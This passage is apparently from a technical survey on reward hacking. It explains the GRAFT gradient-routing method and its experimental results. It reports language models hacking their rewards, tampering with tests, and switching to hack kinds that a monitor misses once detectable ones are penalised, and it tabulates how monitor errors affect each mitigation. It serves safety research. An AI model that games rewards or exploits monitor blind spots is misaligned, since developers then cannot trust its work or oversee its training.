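Penalties and screening both change which responses training favours, so both can favour hacks that the monitor misses. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, leave the reward unchanged and use the monitor to decide which parameters learn from a response. Their method, GRAFT, freezes the original model and adds two sets of new neurons to every layer, the retain adapter and the forget adapter. Both are active while the model generates responses. Training then works as follows:

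1. A response that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters.
2. A flagged response updates only the forget adapter, with double strength.
3. In parallel, the model trains with only the retain adapter on a separate task, ideally one without loopholes, so that this adapter learns to work alone.
4. After training, the developers delete the forget adapter.

If $g_U$ and $g_F$ are the summed gradients of the unflagged and flagged responses, and $g_A$ is the gradient from the separate task, the two updates are proportional to

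$$\Delta\theta_{\text{retain}} \propto g_U + 0 \cdot g_F + g_A, \qquad \Delta\theta_{\text{forget}} \propto g_U + 2\,g_F$$

with each gradient taken for the adapter in question. GRAFT is thus a mask over parameters instead of tokens.

The advantages also need correcting, so GRAFT averages rewards over only the unflagged responses. Suppose four of eight responses are flagged as hacks and have a reward of 1, one is an honest success with a reward of 1, and three are failures with a reward of 0. Averaging all eight rewards gives 0.625. Before rescaling, the honest success would get an advantage of +0.375 and each failure −0.625. These four advantages sum to −1.5, so the retain adapter would learn mostly from penalties. Averaging only the four unflagged rewards gives 0.25, so the success gets +0.75, each failure gets −0.25, and the sum is zero.

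Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT with Qwen3-8B on *Countdown-Code*, after fine-tuning that left the model hacking 4.7% of the time. Their monitor detected every hack of one kind but no others. Without intervention, the model hacked in most responses, using the kind the monitor could detect. With a reward penalty, that kind disappeared and the monitor no longer detected any hacking, but about 26% of responses contained a hack of another kind. Changing the size of the penalty made little difference.

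With GRAFT, the model hacked in up to 38% of responses while both adapters were active. Deleting the forget adapter cut hacking of every kind to almost zero. On a version of the task that doesn't allow hacking, the remaining model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before reinforcement learning, which matched the best alternatives. A control that trained both adapters on everything and then deleted one solved as many problems but still hacked in about 22% of responses, so the drop to almost zero depended on the routing. These are averages over eight runs for GRAFT and three for each alternative.

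### Why undetected hacks disappeared too

The monitor never flagged the other kinds of hack, so GRAFT has to keep them out of the retain adapter some other way. On *Countdown-Code*, they hardly appeared during training. The detectable hack kept its full reward, so training gave the model little incentive to find another. Ward and colleagues add that a new hack has a lower advantage when the model already earns reward by hacking. That holds for ordinary GRPO, but GRAFT's baseline excludes flagged responses, so an unflagged hack keeps a high advantage. More likely, the model samples the detectable hack so often that it rarely samples the others.

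This cannot explain all of the results. The researchers also trained a very small model, SmolLM2-135M, in six toy environments. In one, the model answers simple questions, and some answers earn an extra 0.1 reward for each of four emphatic words. The monitor recognizes only three of the words, and under a reward penalty the model settled on the fourth. With GRAFT, the model kept using both detectable and undetectable hacks in some of these environments, but deleting the forget adapter suppressed both. In these tests the retain adapter was also trained partly with a penalty for flagged responses, so routing was not the only influence.

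Ward and colleagues suggest two further mechanisms. The forget adapter may already make undetected hacks likely, leaving little for the retain adapter to learn. It may also contain features that all the hacks share, so updates strengthen those features instead of creating new ones in the retain adapter. They consider their evidence for both mechanisms limited.

In a larger test, Ward and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3-32B on recorded attempts at programming tasks. Half of the attempts contained hacks, and only a fifth of the hacks were labelled. They then explicitly told the models to cheat on 99 new tasks. The GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated in about 30% of cases. The GRAFT model's true rate could still be as high as 3%, because there were only 99 tasks, and each method had only one training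 run. Without the instruction to cheat, models trained with most methods hacked in fewer than 5% of cases, and GRAFT had no clear advantage.

### When the monitor is wrong

The methods differ in what they need to know and in the damage that a wrong flag or a missed hack does:

| Method | What it must identify | Effect of a missed hack | Effect of flagging honest work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward targeting | Where the reasoning ends, and which responses have a bad output | The hack keeps its reward, though the reasoning may still reveal it | The output changes for no good reason |
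| Penalty on the response | Which responses are hacks | The hack gains on those the monitor catches | The model learns to avoid good solutions |
| Screening | Which responses are hacks | Training reinforces the hack | Training loses useful examples |
| Shortcut score | A direction in the internal states that separates hacks from honest work | The hack gains on the rest of its group | A correct response loses its reward |
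| GRAFT | Which responses are hacks, for at least one common kind | Both adapters learn the hack, and deletion may leave some of it | Deletion removes useful abilities |

GRAFT works best on missed hacks that have something in common with the flagged ones. The retain adapter can learn hacks that don't. Even when the monitor is right, GRAFT can fail if the model comes to hack in every response, because the retain adapter then has no honest solutions to learn from. Some useful abilities may also end up in the forget adapter, because unflagged responses train both adapters. In the toy environments, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a reward penalty. Without the separate training of the retain adapter, performance fell almost to zero in two of the six environments.

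The comparison also favours GRAFT in that Ward and colleagues chose tasks and monitors for which penalties were known to fail. The monitors in their reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with fixed blind spots, not language models. How often penalties fail this way in practice is unknown. Developers with several monitors could use some for penalties and others for routing.

GRAFT also treats each response as a unit. If a model solves a problem correctly and then tampers with the tests, flagging the response sends both the solution and the tampering to the forget adapter. Routing only the tokens that carry out the hack would keep the solution out of that adapter, but the monitor would then have to locate the hack as well as detect it.
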